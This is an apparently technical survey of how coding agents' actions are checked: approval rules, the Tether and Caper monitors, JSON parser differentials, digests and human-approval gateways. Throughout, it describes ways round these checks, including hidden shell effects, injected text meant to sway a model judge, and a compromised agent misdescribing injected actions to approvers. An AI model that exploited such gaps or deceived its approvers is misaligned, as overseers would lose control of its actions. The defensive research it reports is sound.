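Many users who tire of approving commands write *prefix rules*, which allow any command that begins with certain words. These rules are often too narrow, so users still have to answer prompts for harmless commands. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change. The rule covers `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes before `view`. Anthropic warns that patterns for a command's arguments are "fragile". A rule that limits the download program `curl` to addresses starting with `http://github.com/` won't match an `https` address on the same site, or a command that puts an option before the address.

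Shortening the prefix removes the prompts and nearly all of the protection. Many Claude Code users have written rules for `python` commands that have this problem. According to Anthropic, 43% of active command-line users had such a rule for Python or another interpreter in June 2026, and another 5% allowed every shell command. Anthropic calls the two "essentially equivalent in practice". Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, but Anthropic admits that any list of them "will inevitably be incomplete".

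OpenAI recommends precise prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. Even this prefix permits more than it appears to, because tests are programs and a coding agent often writes them.

Codex and Claude Code also parse commands before applying the rules. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part. If the text contains a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one opaque string, so a rule for one of the commands inside it doesn't apply. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command. In effect, both products define a small, manageable part of the shell's language and handle the rest cautiously, which is close to LangSec's advice.

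After the check, a real shell usually reads the original command text again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the checks in eight coding agents, including Codex but not Claude Code, and found that all eight allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, applies the first view about as fully as a shell allows. It translates a strict subset of the shell language into a typed plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs directly from it, so no shell reads the text a second time. It also lists the permitted options for about twenty common programs. These lists are essential, since an earlier prototype without them admitted 32 of 55 test cases in which the danger came from how an ordinary program treats its own arguments.

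In a test with ten models, none of 90 attacks succeeded against ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a check. The models completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, down from 93, and the smaller models accounted for most of the loss. The six strongest models completed all 36 standard development tasks. But ShellPlan's guarantee about effects covers only the programs on its lists. If a company's policy also allows `make`, ShellPlan controls how `make` starts but not what the Makefile does.

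### Tether: run the command, then decide

The other approach is to run the command where its changes can be reviewed before they are applied. Lamprou and colleagues built a tool called `try` that does this. A command run under `try` can read the user's real files, but its changes go into a temporary directory. The user then inspects the changes and applies or discards them. For example, `try` can show which files a search-and-delete command would remove, even if the command has no preview mode. Lamprou and colleagues designed the tool to protect against accidents, not against programs that deliberately try to get around it.

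Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, extended the idea to agents that may be hostile and replaced the human inspector with a formal policy. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system.
2. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a network. A proxy holds outgoing web requests.
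3. It translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates its own records.
5. If the policy allows the actions, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the web requests. Otherwise it discards them.

There are eleven abstract actions. Six concern files: `read`, `write`, `create`, `delete`, `copy` and `concatenate`. Four concern the network: `sendNet`, `uploadNet`, `recvNet` and `downloadNet`. The last, `escalatePrivilege`, covers attempts to gain an administrator's powers.

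A single command can make thousands of system calls, and the translation depends on their order. When a program changes a file, Tether classifies the change by which files the program has already read. The change counts as a `write` if the program has read no other file, a `copy` if it has read one, and a `concatenate` if it has read several. This rule is deliberately pessimistic because system calls don't show which data influenced the output. For example, a script that reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date into `b.txt` counts as copying `a.txt`.

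### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues explain the policy with a company that keeps a server inventory in one file and a harmless status report in another. The agent may read the inventory and upload the report to GitHub, but the inventory must stay inside the company. Every file has a label from the scale Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, and a simplified policy allows uploads of Public files only.

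| Step | What the agent runs | Action that Tether infers | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload the report again | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character, so no rule about the text of a single command can separate them. What separates them is the label, which changed in step 2 under this rule for copying a source *s* to a destination *d*:

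label(*d*) := label(*s*) ⊔ location(*d*)

The expression *a* ⊔ *b* means the lowest label that is at least as strict as both *a* and *b*. On a simple scale, that is the stricter of the two. The term location(*d*) is the location label of the folder that holds the destination. Here the folder is Public, so the report's new label is Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive. For `concatenate`, the rule joins the labels of all the sources.

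Tether treats reading differently, because what a command prints to the screen enters the model's context. The monitor keeps one label *T* for everything the agent has read so far. Reading a file *r* sets *T* to *T* ⊔ label(*r*), and writing to *r* sets label(*r*) to label(*r*) ⊔ *T*. If the agent displayed the inventory, everything it wrote afterwards would count as at least Sensitive, and under the full policy it could no longer upload anything to GitHub. The copy in step 2 does not change *T*, because the inventory's contents never reached the model, so the agent can still upload other public files.

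Labels also keep the policy short. Cedar, which keeps no state, would have to treat both uploads alike. Dogwood, a newer AWS tool, adds a record of past events to Cedar. But according to Sistla and colleagues, its rules have to trace every chain of copies through that record. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 39 when *m* and *k* are both three. A broader Dogwood rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template. In Tether, one rule is enough because each copy passes the label on.

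### A small language that the agent never writes

Tether still has a narrow, formal channel, but places it at the monitor's input. The agent can write any shell command, and the monitor receives only a list of typed actions with their files and network addresses, which it checks by rule. The agent has no field in which to claim that the duty manager approved the upload, and the monitor uses no model that such a claim could persuade. This gives the first group what it wanted from a request format without requiring the agent to learn a new language.

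The small language also makes proofs possible. The full policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it in Lean for runs of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the context of an agent that started without any. Another is that Sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services.

These proofs start from the abstract actions, so they assume that the translation in step 3 is right. *ClawLess* (2026), which presents a similar system, argues that system calls are a good place to enforce a policy because the interface has become very stable. But it also describes a significant gap between those calls and the terms in which people write policies. Tether's translator fills that gap and so takes over the parser's role. If the translator misses one way of moving data between files, a label stays too low and the monitor approves an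 action it should have refused.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translator by generating chains of file operations, working out the correct abstract actions directly from each chain, and then carrying out the same chain with randomly chosen real commands. Any difference in the verdict or the labels pointed to a fault. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks, and the model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain, but each repair closes its gap permanently, which rewording a model's instructions cannot guarantee.

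### What the 100% covers

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on realistic servers. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they ran an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

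The results cover only runs that were *in scope*. In these runs, the researchers could reproduce the environment, every action ran in the foreground, where Tether could trace it, and Tether could model what each action meant. This leaves out runs with database queries or background processes, as well as attacks that are harmful only because of what the agent wrote, such as bad code in a file it was allowed to edit.

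| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
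| | Auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Because of how the researchers chose the runs, the 100% is closer to a check that Tether works as designed than to an estimate of how many attacks it would stop. They judged that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena need a model to read the content. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, if its policy prohibited background processes and databases. The paper isn't clear about what these are percentages of. If they refer to all the attack runs the researchers could replay, only about 36% of those in MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% in LinuxArena were in scope. Sistla and colleagues also don't report how much ordinary work the wider prohibition would stop, which would probably be a lot on a server that depends on a database.

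The comparison with auto mode favours Tether because it leaves out the attacks that only a model could recognise. But auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts with either set of rules, which supports the case for observing effects. Giving auto mode the policy didn't raise its overall recall, though it then blocked fewer ordinary runs than Tether on LinuxArena.

Tether's false-positive rates are more informative, although they may be somewhat lower than they would be in practice. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy with a language model's help by running drafts on benchmark recordings, and they don't mention a separate set for the final test. They also set each task's labels and permitted addresses from its description, which somebody would have to do in a real company too.

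Of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether blocked, 57 involved an edit to a protected file or a connection to an outside address that the task hadn't mentioned. A company might well want to hear about those. The other 17 came from the pessimistic translation. A search through every folder opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked runs are honest. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether's average false-positive rate of 4.7% across both benchmarks would stop about 47 honest runs for every attack it caught.

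### A model that reads the effects

Formal rules can't determine whether the user wanted a particular file deleted, so Wu and colleagues' own monitor, Caper, uses a language model to judge a command's observed effects. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and condenses the system calls into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. On SABER the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record. The model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

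The hidden-damage tasks show how much observing the effects helps. In the second row below, the same model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentions, and nothing ran beforehand.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

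Predicting effects made the judge safer but did not reduce its false alarms on harmless commands. Observing the effects removed nearly all of those false alarms. On SABER's broader set of tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval.

When the judge received only the command and the observed effects, without the dialogue, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell to 1.0% and the judge blocked no harmless twins. This seems to be only limited support for a trimmed record, because the destroyed files in these tasks were always ones the user wanted to keep, so the judge had little need to know the user's wishes. A weaker model gained less from the reports. Its false alarms dropped from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

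Caper also reintroduces the risk of persuasion. Its reports can include the changed lines of a text file, and someone may have written those lines to influence the judge. Wu and colleagues tell the judge to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as instructions, but neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Tether's monitor avoids this risk because it never reads the files' contents.

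### What the operating system can't report

Tether is seriously limited here because the hotel's bookings are in a database. It can detect that a script has connected to the database server, but it doesn't interpret the queries, so it can't tell a cancellation of 4471 from a cancellation of 4472. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding abstract actions for databases. Until someone builds them, the typed request `cancel_reservation` gives a monitor more information than the system calls do. Caper's check on databases stored in local files is cruder. In one test, it stopped a command that had also deleted three tables, because the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB.

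Effects outside the machine are harder still, because a rollback can't undo them. Tether's proxy decides whether to allow each web request based on the actions recorded so far. If the hotel's script emailed the guest a confirmation and then made a forbidden change to a file, Tether could discard the change, but the guest would already have the email. Caper keeps the network off while it observes. This is safer, but a command can't get a real response from a remote server. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what it has changed after each command and lets it undo the damage. On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than with no approval. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password once it has been sent.

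A company can also prevent such effects without judging individual commands. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes an environment in which most of the file system is read-only, network traffic has to pass through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and every program the agent starts inherits the same limits. A forbidden action fails with an ordinary error. These fixed limits are simple and hard for an agent to argue its way past, but they can't distinguish the first upload of the status report from the second.

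Some harm breaks no rule about files or networks. If the hotel asks a coding agent to tidy up its price calculator and the agent introduces a wrong discount, the operating system reports an ordinary change to a file the agent was supposed to change. *ActPlane* (2026), another system that enforces policies at this level, is designed to target only 45% of the policies in its dataset and leaves rules about content to tools that analyse code. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language model that reads such changes and reports them to the monitor as further abstract actions. The monitor's guarantees would then depend on that model's judgement.

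## Whether the monitor and the executor act on the same request

System calls reveal little about a database, so a monitor at the hotel has to rely on the request itself, which most agents write in JSON. JSON's syntax is close to what LangSec recommends. Its grammar fits on a page, a deterministic stack machine can read it, and any two programs that follow it strictly will split a message into the same parts. The programs can still end up with different values, because the grammar doesn't define several aspects of meaning and parsers can handle these differently.

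### What JSON leaves open

Suppose a bug in the agent's framework writes the field `reservation` twice in one request, first with the value 4471 and then with 4472. The request is still valid JSON, because the internet standard RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), only recommends unique names: "The names within an object SHOULD be unique." Bray calls the behaviour of programs that receive such a request "unpredictable". Many keep only the last value, some report an error, and others return both. A monitor that kept the first value would approve the cancellation of reservation 4471 while an executor that kept the last cancelled 4472, and neither program would be breaking the standard.

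The parallel standards from Ecma International and ISO are looser still. As *duplicate names in json* notes, they don't require unique names and leave the matter to whoever uses JSON for a particular purpose. In October 2025 a reader reported this difference as an error in RFC 8259, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that the report was rejected the next day. In *RFC 8259 STD 90* (2017), a post about the standard's publication, Bray recommends basing new protocols on I-JSON, a stricter profile that forbids repeated names, rather than on RFC 8259.

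Large numbers cause a similar problem. JSON sets no limit on their length, but many programs store every number in a 64-bit format that represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. Above that, different numbers can be stored as the same value, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 is read as 9,007,199,254,740,992. The hotel's four-digit reservation numbers are too short to be affected, but with seventeen-digit identifiers, a monitor that kept every digit could check one booking while an executor that rounded acted on another.

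Letter case and undeclared fields are the other two common gaps. Bray notes that programs will agree about names if they decode any escaped characters and then compare the results exactly, which makes `reservation` and `Reservation` different names, but some libraries ignore case for convenience. JSON also has no list of permitted names, so developers usually supply one in JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data. A schema accepts fields it doesn't mention unless its author sets `additionalProperties` to false. One program may then discard an unexpected field while the next one acts on it.

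RFC 8259 also lets a parser accept "non-JSON forms or extensions", although programs that write JSON must follow the grammar strictly. This is Postel's law again, and it means a parser can conform to the standard without doing full recognition.

### Why a grammar can't require unique names

No context-free grammar can repair this by forbidding repeated names if a name may be any string. A deterministic stack machine can't do the check even for objects with exactly two names. If it could accept only the objects whose names differ, swapping its yes and no answers would let it pick out the objects whose names match. But a stack can't match two copies of an arbitrary word, because it returns the letters of the first copy in reverse order. A stack machine that is allowed to guess can check two names by guessing a position where they differ, but it can't check that three names all differ from one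 another.

With a fixed schema, a parser can check for repeated names using a fixed number of states. If the hotel's request may contain only `action`, `reservation` and `reason`, the parser just has to track which of the three it has already read, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. Twenty permitted names give about a million possibilities, which a program can still record in twenty bits. When one object contains another, the parser puts its record for the outer object on a stack until the inner one ends. This method fails only if part of the schema lets the agent make up its own names, such as a set of labels for a booking.

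Ordinary code can check any object for repeated names by keeping a list of the names so far. The theoretical limit still matters because a parser generated from JSON's grammar won't include this check, so a developer has to add it by hand and in the right place. Schema validators usually examine the data structure that the parser has built. If the parser has already dropped one of two reservation numbers, the validator receives a request with only one number and can't detect the duplicate.

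### Three parsing flaws from 2026

Developers of agent software repaired at least three faults of this kind in the first half of 2026. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions in another program. JSON-RPC requires exact field names, but the official MCP library for the programming language Go used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores case when it matches names to fields. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, this could have let a message bypass inspection by an intermediary. The entry classes the flaw as an "Interpretation Conflict", which LangSec calls a parser differential. Version 1.3.1 of the library switched to a parser that respects case.

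According to GitLab's advisory of March 2026, the new parser also had a matching fault, treating some distinct names as equal. The library's developers corrected this in version 1.4.1. Switching parsers is therefore not enough by itself, because the new parser has to interpret the message the same way as every other program that reads it.

The second product, Envoy AI Gateway, passes MCP messages between agents and tools. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a parser differential in which the gateway matched names too loosely and then rewrote the message as it had parsed it. An earlier check might therefore have approved a different request from the one the gateway sent. Version 0.6.0 fixed this, and the open vulnerability database OSV lists the same version in *GO-2026-5121* (2026).

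Handley and colleagues' normaliser also rewrote messages, but it did so before the intrusion detector examined them. If a gateway rewrites a request after the monitor has approved it, the executor may receive a request that the monitor did not approve.

### Five remedies and what they assume

In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that many parsers in agent systems interpret the same request differently. Parsing each request once and passing on the result eliminated these differences in their tests. Developers have at least four other remedies, each of which depends on something outside itself.

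| Remedy | What it deals with | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Strict schema | Undeclared fields, wrong types, numbers out of range | Monitor and executor enforce the same schema, and the parser underneath rejects repeated names |
| Canonical JSON | Differences in order, spacing and the spelling of values | Every program implements the rules identically |
| Machine-checked parser | Programming errors in the parser | The format's description is right, and both sides use a parser built from it |
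| Differential testing | The disagreements that the test finds | The tested versions are the ones in use |
| Parsing once | Disagreement between monitor and executor | The parsed request arrives unaltered, and no later program parses its contents differently |

Canonical JSON needs the most explanation. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, start from I-JSON, so repeated names are already out. They then remove spaces between the parts, sort the names in each object, and fix a single spelling for every number and string. The hotel's request becomes:

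`{"action":"cancel_reservation","reason":"guest called;4472 stays","reservation":4471}`

The reason now comes before the reservation number because the fields are sorted alphabetically. The result would be the same if the agent had written the number as `4471.0` or `4.471e3`.

Rundgren and colleagues intended the canonical form mainly for computing signatures, while the message itself travels in any form. They note that programs can also send the canonical form directly. An executor at the hotel could require this by parsing each message, writing the result out in canonical form, and refusing the request if that text differs from what it received. Besides untidy spacing, this test would catch cases where the parser dropped a repeated field, changed the case of a name or rounded a long number, since each of these changes would show up in the text it wrote out.

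Canonical forms have a poor record in XML, where ruby-saml's developers had to add a second parser to produce one. Rundgren and colleagues expect less trouble with JSON because it has no default values and no namespaces (XML's system of prefixes for names). But agents should still send identifiers beyond the 2⁵³ limit as strings, since the scheme stores numbers in the 64-bit format. The scheme also leaves accented letters as they arrive. Unicode allows two encodings of the é in "José", so two requests that look identical on a screen can have different canonical forms.

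Programs can also get the rules slightly wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of the style RFC 8785 requires. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would have computed a different fingerprint and refused a legitimate action. The error is inconvenient, but it fails closed. A hotel can avoid it by stating prices as whole numbers of cents.

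Machine-checked parsers address the programming errors that Ali and Smith found behind many differentials. EverParse, a Microsoft Research project, turns the description of a binary format into C code with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described. Its developers have since applied the method to CBOR, a binary relative of JSON, including a deterministic form that permits only one encoding of each value. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Joomy Korkut of Bloomberg presented Crane, which converts programs proved correct in the Rocq proof checker, including parsers, into C++ for production systems. Each proof covers only one parser, so if the monitor uses a proved parser and the booking server uses whatever came with its web framework, the two can still read the same request differently.

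Differential testing compares how two parsers handle the same input. Applegate and Kellas's fuzzer for pickle, for example, compares the errors that Python's implementations raise and the changes in their internal state. Such a test can reveal disagreements between a monitor's parser and an executor's, but it can't prove that there are none. It also has to be repeated after every update, as the history of the MCP library for Go suggests.

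Parsing once seems the strongest of the five for agents, because it leaves no second reading of the request to compare with the first. GitHub's diagnosis of ruby-saml supported the same conclusion. Tether does something similar with effects by applying the file changes it has already inspected instead of running the command again. Parsing only once is difficult, because the booking server still builds a database command from the request, and an argument may itself hold JSON that a tool will parse later. Brady and Smith, at the same LangSec workshop, offered a rule for placing checks inside a single program: a value keeps its validated status until a function modifies it, and then it needs a new check. By the same rule, any component that changes a request after the verdict has to send it back to the monitor.

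### Tying a verdict to one action

The monitor and the executor often run on different machines, so the executor needs a way to tell that the request in front of it is the one the monitor approved. A *digest* provides this. It is a fingerprint of fixed length, usually computed with a function called SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one. With canonical JSON the calculation is:

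digest = SHA-256(canonical form of the parsed request)

The monitor includes this digest in its verdict. The executor computes the digest of the request it is about to carry out and compares it with the monitor's. If anyone has changed 4471 to 4472 in the meantime, the digests differ and the executor refuses.

Both programs have to compute the digest from the values they use. If they read a request differently, their digests won't match and the request will be refused, which is much easier to notice than a silent parser differential. Hashing the raw bytes would miss the disagreement, because a request with two reservation numbers would produce the same digest on both sides even if the programs picked different numbers.

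When the monitor is a language model, the digest can identify only the request from which the framework wrote the model's prompt, because no program can hash the model's interpretation of it. The digest guarantees that the executor gets that request, whether or not the model understood it. For a shell command, it guarantees the same text but not the same effect, as with Tether's two identical uploads.

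The hotel's records can also change between the verdict and the action. For example, the monitor might confirm at two o'clock that the guest with reservation 4471 hasn't checked in, and pass the request to a manager for approval. If the guest checks in at half past two and the manager approves the request at three, the digest still matches, and the server cancels the booking of a guest who has already checked in.

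The hotel's server could lock the record from the check until the cancellation, which works for a few milliseconds but not for an hour. It could instead check the rule again just before acting. Or the request could include the record's version number, so that the server cancels 4471 only if nobody has changed it since the monitor checked it. The digest would then cover part of the state, and somebody would have to decide how much to include. If it covered every booking at the hotel, another guest's reservation would void the approval, but if it covered only the guest's name, it would not change when the guest checked in.

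### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, puts these pieces together in a gate that stands directly before the executor. The gate's *action manifest* is a record of everything that an approval depends on. It includes the digest of the canonical action, a one-time number, the identity on whose behalf the agent acts, the version of the policy and a snapshot of the relevant trusted state. A request passes through six steps, shown here for the hotel:

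1. The gate puts the request into canonical form and starts its manifest.
2. It checks whether each protected field got its value from a source with authority over that field. The reservation number comes from an email, which anyone could have written, so trusted code first has to validate it and release it for this one field. The reason can pass as plain data.
3. If the executor will interpret an argument as code or as a change to files, trusted code works out the exact effect and the gate checks that this effect has authorisation.
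4. The gate checks whether the action may happen now, given the task, the budget and the number of earlier attempts. The permission for this is a *capability* tied to the manifest.
5. A ledger marks the capability as spent and issues a *lease*, so two copies of the request can't both use it.
6. The executor runs the action, and only with that lease.

The second step resembles the `endorse` command in LLMbda, except that here fixed code rather than the planning model controls what is released. Each release also applies to only one field. For example, a file path taken from an error log may fill the field for the file to edit, but not the field that records whether somebody approved the edit.

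The third step shows that a digest can cover more than the text of a request. For a database command, the authorisation covers the parsed statement, its parameters, the database's structure, the role that runs it and the tables it may change. For a change to a code project, it covers the contents and permissions of each affected file before and after the change, and the version of the project the change starts from. If another developer updates the project in the meantime, the change no longer matches its manifest and the gate refuses it.

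Santos-Grueiro tested this on 400 tasks in code repositories and observed no action that ran without authority for its fields, its effect and its timing. The agents safely completed 231 of the tasks. In 73 others the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change never received authorisation, and in 35 an authorised change didn't solve the problem. About a third of the tasks therefore stopped before anything ran. The results include no figure for the same agents without the gate, so it's hard to say how much the gate reduced the number of completed tasks.

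A second comparison tested the gate against a strict schema on 192 constructed cases. With the schema alone, every request was well formed and none went to the tool the attacker wanted, but untrusted text supplied protected values in all 192. Santos-Grueiro counts each of these as an unauthorised execution, and the gate allowed none. This supports the claim that a schema checks a value's form but not its source. The measure records only where values came from, so it doesn't show whether they did any harm.

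To test whether the gate needs all its parts, Santos-Grueiro also ran simplified versions on 20 attacks. A version that tracked only the sources of arguments stopped 12. One with permissions for each field but no ledger stopped 10, and one with the ledger but no check on fields stopped 8. The full gate stopped all 20 and let through all six legitimate requests. The gate's designer chose these cases to exercise its parts, so the results show that the parts do different jobs but give little indication of how often each would matter.

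Someone still has to classify every field of every tool. The 24 tools in the evaluation had 149 fields, 85 of them protected. The first audit of the policies written for that evaluation found 18 faults, nine of them serious. The ledger also can't guarantee that an outside service acts exactly once. If the booking server cancels a reservation and the connection drops before it replies, the agent's side can't tell whether the cancellation went through, and a retry is safe only if the server recognises the repeat.

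### Faramesh and equivalent requests

RFC 8785 removes differences in how the same JSON data is written, but two requests can also use different words for the same action. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) proposes a canonical form that would remove those differences too. In one example, an English instruction to deploy a payments service, a call to a tool named `deploy` and a call to a tool named `release` all become the same *canonical action*. A canonical action has seven parts: the actor, the system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how widely the effects could spread, and the context.

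Fatmi requires that every action have exactly one canonical form, that equivalent requests have the same form, that the conversion always give the same result, and that each decision refer to the digest of one canonical action. The monitor uses the canonical action, the policy and the current state to decide whether to permit the action, refuse it or wait for approval. The executor accepts only a signed permit that includes the action's digest, the policy's version and a digest of the state. If the policy or the state has changed, the permit is void.

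The second condition is hard to meet because no general method can decide whether two programs have the same effect. In practice, somebody has to list the equivalent words and fields for each tool, and any entry could merge two requests that differ. Fatmi's own trace gives an email the same canonical form with and without a stray space after its text. That's harmless in an email, but a space can change the meaning of a Python program. Merging is safe if the executor carries out the canonical action, but if it carried out the agent's original request, the monitor would have no way to detect the difference. English instructions are riskier still, since a program has to interpret them before it can convert them.

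Fatmi's evaluation ran on one laptop-class computer with simulated tools. Ten thousand conversions produced the same digest, and the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. A million copies of one request from 64 parallel workers never led to a second execution, and every attempt to reach a tool without a matching permit failed. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defined as the share of attempts that didn't end in an execution without a valid permit. This would mean that seven attempts in 10,000 did end that way, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, but a gate that fails closed should have stopped those too.

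Faramesh identifies repeated requests by their digest, so a guest who deliberately orders the same breakfast twice might get only one, unless something in the context distinguishes the orders. The one-time number in Santos-Grueiro's manifest avoids this problem.

### Approval by a person

When a person gives the verdict, the request has to match both what the person read and what the executor runs. Kodathala and colleagues cite a similar requirement in European payment rules from 2018. The code that confirms an online payment must be tied to the amount and payee shown on the payer's screen, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

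Agent software mostly falls short of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and tools for building agents. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether each approval was tied to the action's arguments. Three passed, one passed partly, and the other four allowed the action to change after approval. OpenAI's Agents SDK, which passed, ties each approval to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. In five mechanisms, a used approval could work again if the program returned to an earlier saved state.

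Their own design, ASU, uses a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't control. At the hotel it would work like this:

1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which turns it into a canonical description of the action and computes the digest.
2. The gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. The manager's phone displays a card that the gateway has generated from the description. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
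4. If the manager agrees, the phone signs the digest together with the reference number and a one-time value.
5. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the description it stored in step 2. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, the gateway reports a mismatch and does nothing.

The last step is a form of parsing once, since the gateway never returns to the agent's text. The gateway also handles one kind of changed state, in which a file path leads through a symbolic link, which points to another file and can change after approval. If the gateway runs on the machine that will carry out the action, it follows such links before it computes the digest and stores the real path. The description doesn't include the file's contents, though, so a manager who approved sending a report could still send a later version of it. Santos-Grueiro's authorisation for writing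 a file also covers the bytes.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols or proves that none exist within a model. Tamarin confirmed that each approval leads to at most one execution. The stronger result, that the person approved the action that ran, holds under three assumptions: the person bases the decision on the card and not on the agent's explanation, no outsider can register a phone in the person's name, and the approval page displays the card that matches the digest. The third is necessary because the phone signs the digest without displaying what the digest stands for.

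In scripted tests, four ways of misusing an approval after it was granted always succeeded when the approval named only the session, but never succeeded against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected, since an approval that names one action can't be used for another.

The card's effect was less predictable. In 609 combinations of a task and an injected action, a compromised agent described the injected action to the approver as the one the user wanted. A simulated approver who compared the displayed text with the task approved 54% of these actions when the agent wrote the text and 3% when the gateway wrote it. For an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card made a difference only when the explanation was no longer shown.

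Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had put placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. No people took part in these tests, so the results don't show how carefully a hotel manager would read the card. The phone also added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own machine, because no test attacked that machine's display.

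The 3% that got past the careful simulated approver were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. No card appeared for these actions, so there was no approval for a digest to protect.

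## What a valid message can still carry

A digest can show that the executor has the same request the monitor approved, but not that the request is right. Three properties of a message are easy to confuse, and a format can provide one without the others:

- *One reading*: every program that follows the grammar gets the same values from the message.
- *No instructions*: no valid message can contain a sentence that diverts a model from its task.
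- *Truth*: the values match the facts.

Suppose the hotel drops the free-text reason and accepts only requests like this one, where `purpose` has to be one of eight fixed codes:

`{"action":"cancel_reservation","customer":1038,"purpose":"guest_request","reservation":4472}`

Customer 1038 is the guest who wanted to cancel 4471 and keep 4472. Every strict parser gets the same four values from this request, and none of those values can hold a sentence. But the stated purpose is false, because the guest asked for the opposite. An agent working through several emails could also enter the number of a customer who never wrote, and the request would still be valid.

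| Request | One reading | No instructions | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy message with a stray semicolon in an honest note | No | No | Yes |
| A JSON request to cancel 4472, with the false reason that the duty manager approved it | Yes | No | No |
| The typed request above | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can establish that a message has only one reading by examining the grammar and the parsers. To rule out instructions, the developer must also assume something about how the model reacts to typed values, as Dongol's theorem does. Whether the message is true depends on facts outside it. The booking system can confirm that 4472 belongs to customer 1038, but only the email shows what the customer wanted. Poll (2024) notes in *Secure Input Handling* that ordinary software can likewise interpret its input correctly and still have faulty logic or a missing access check.

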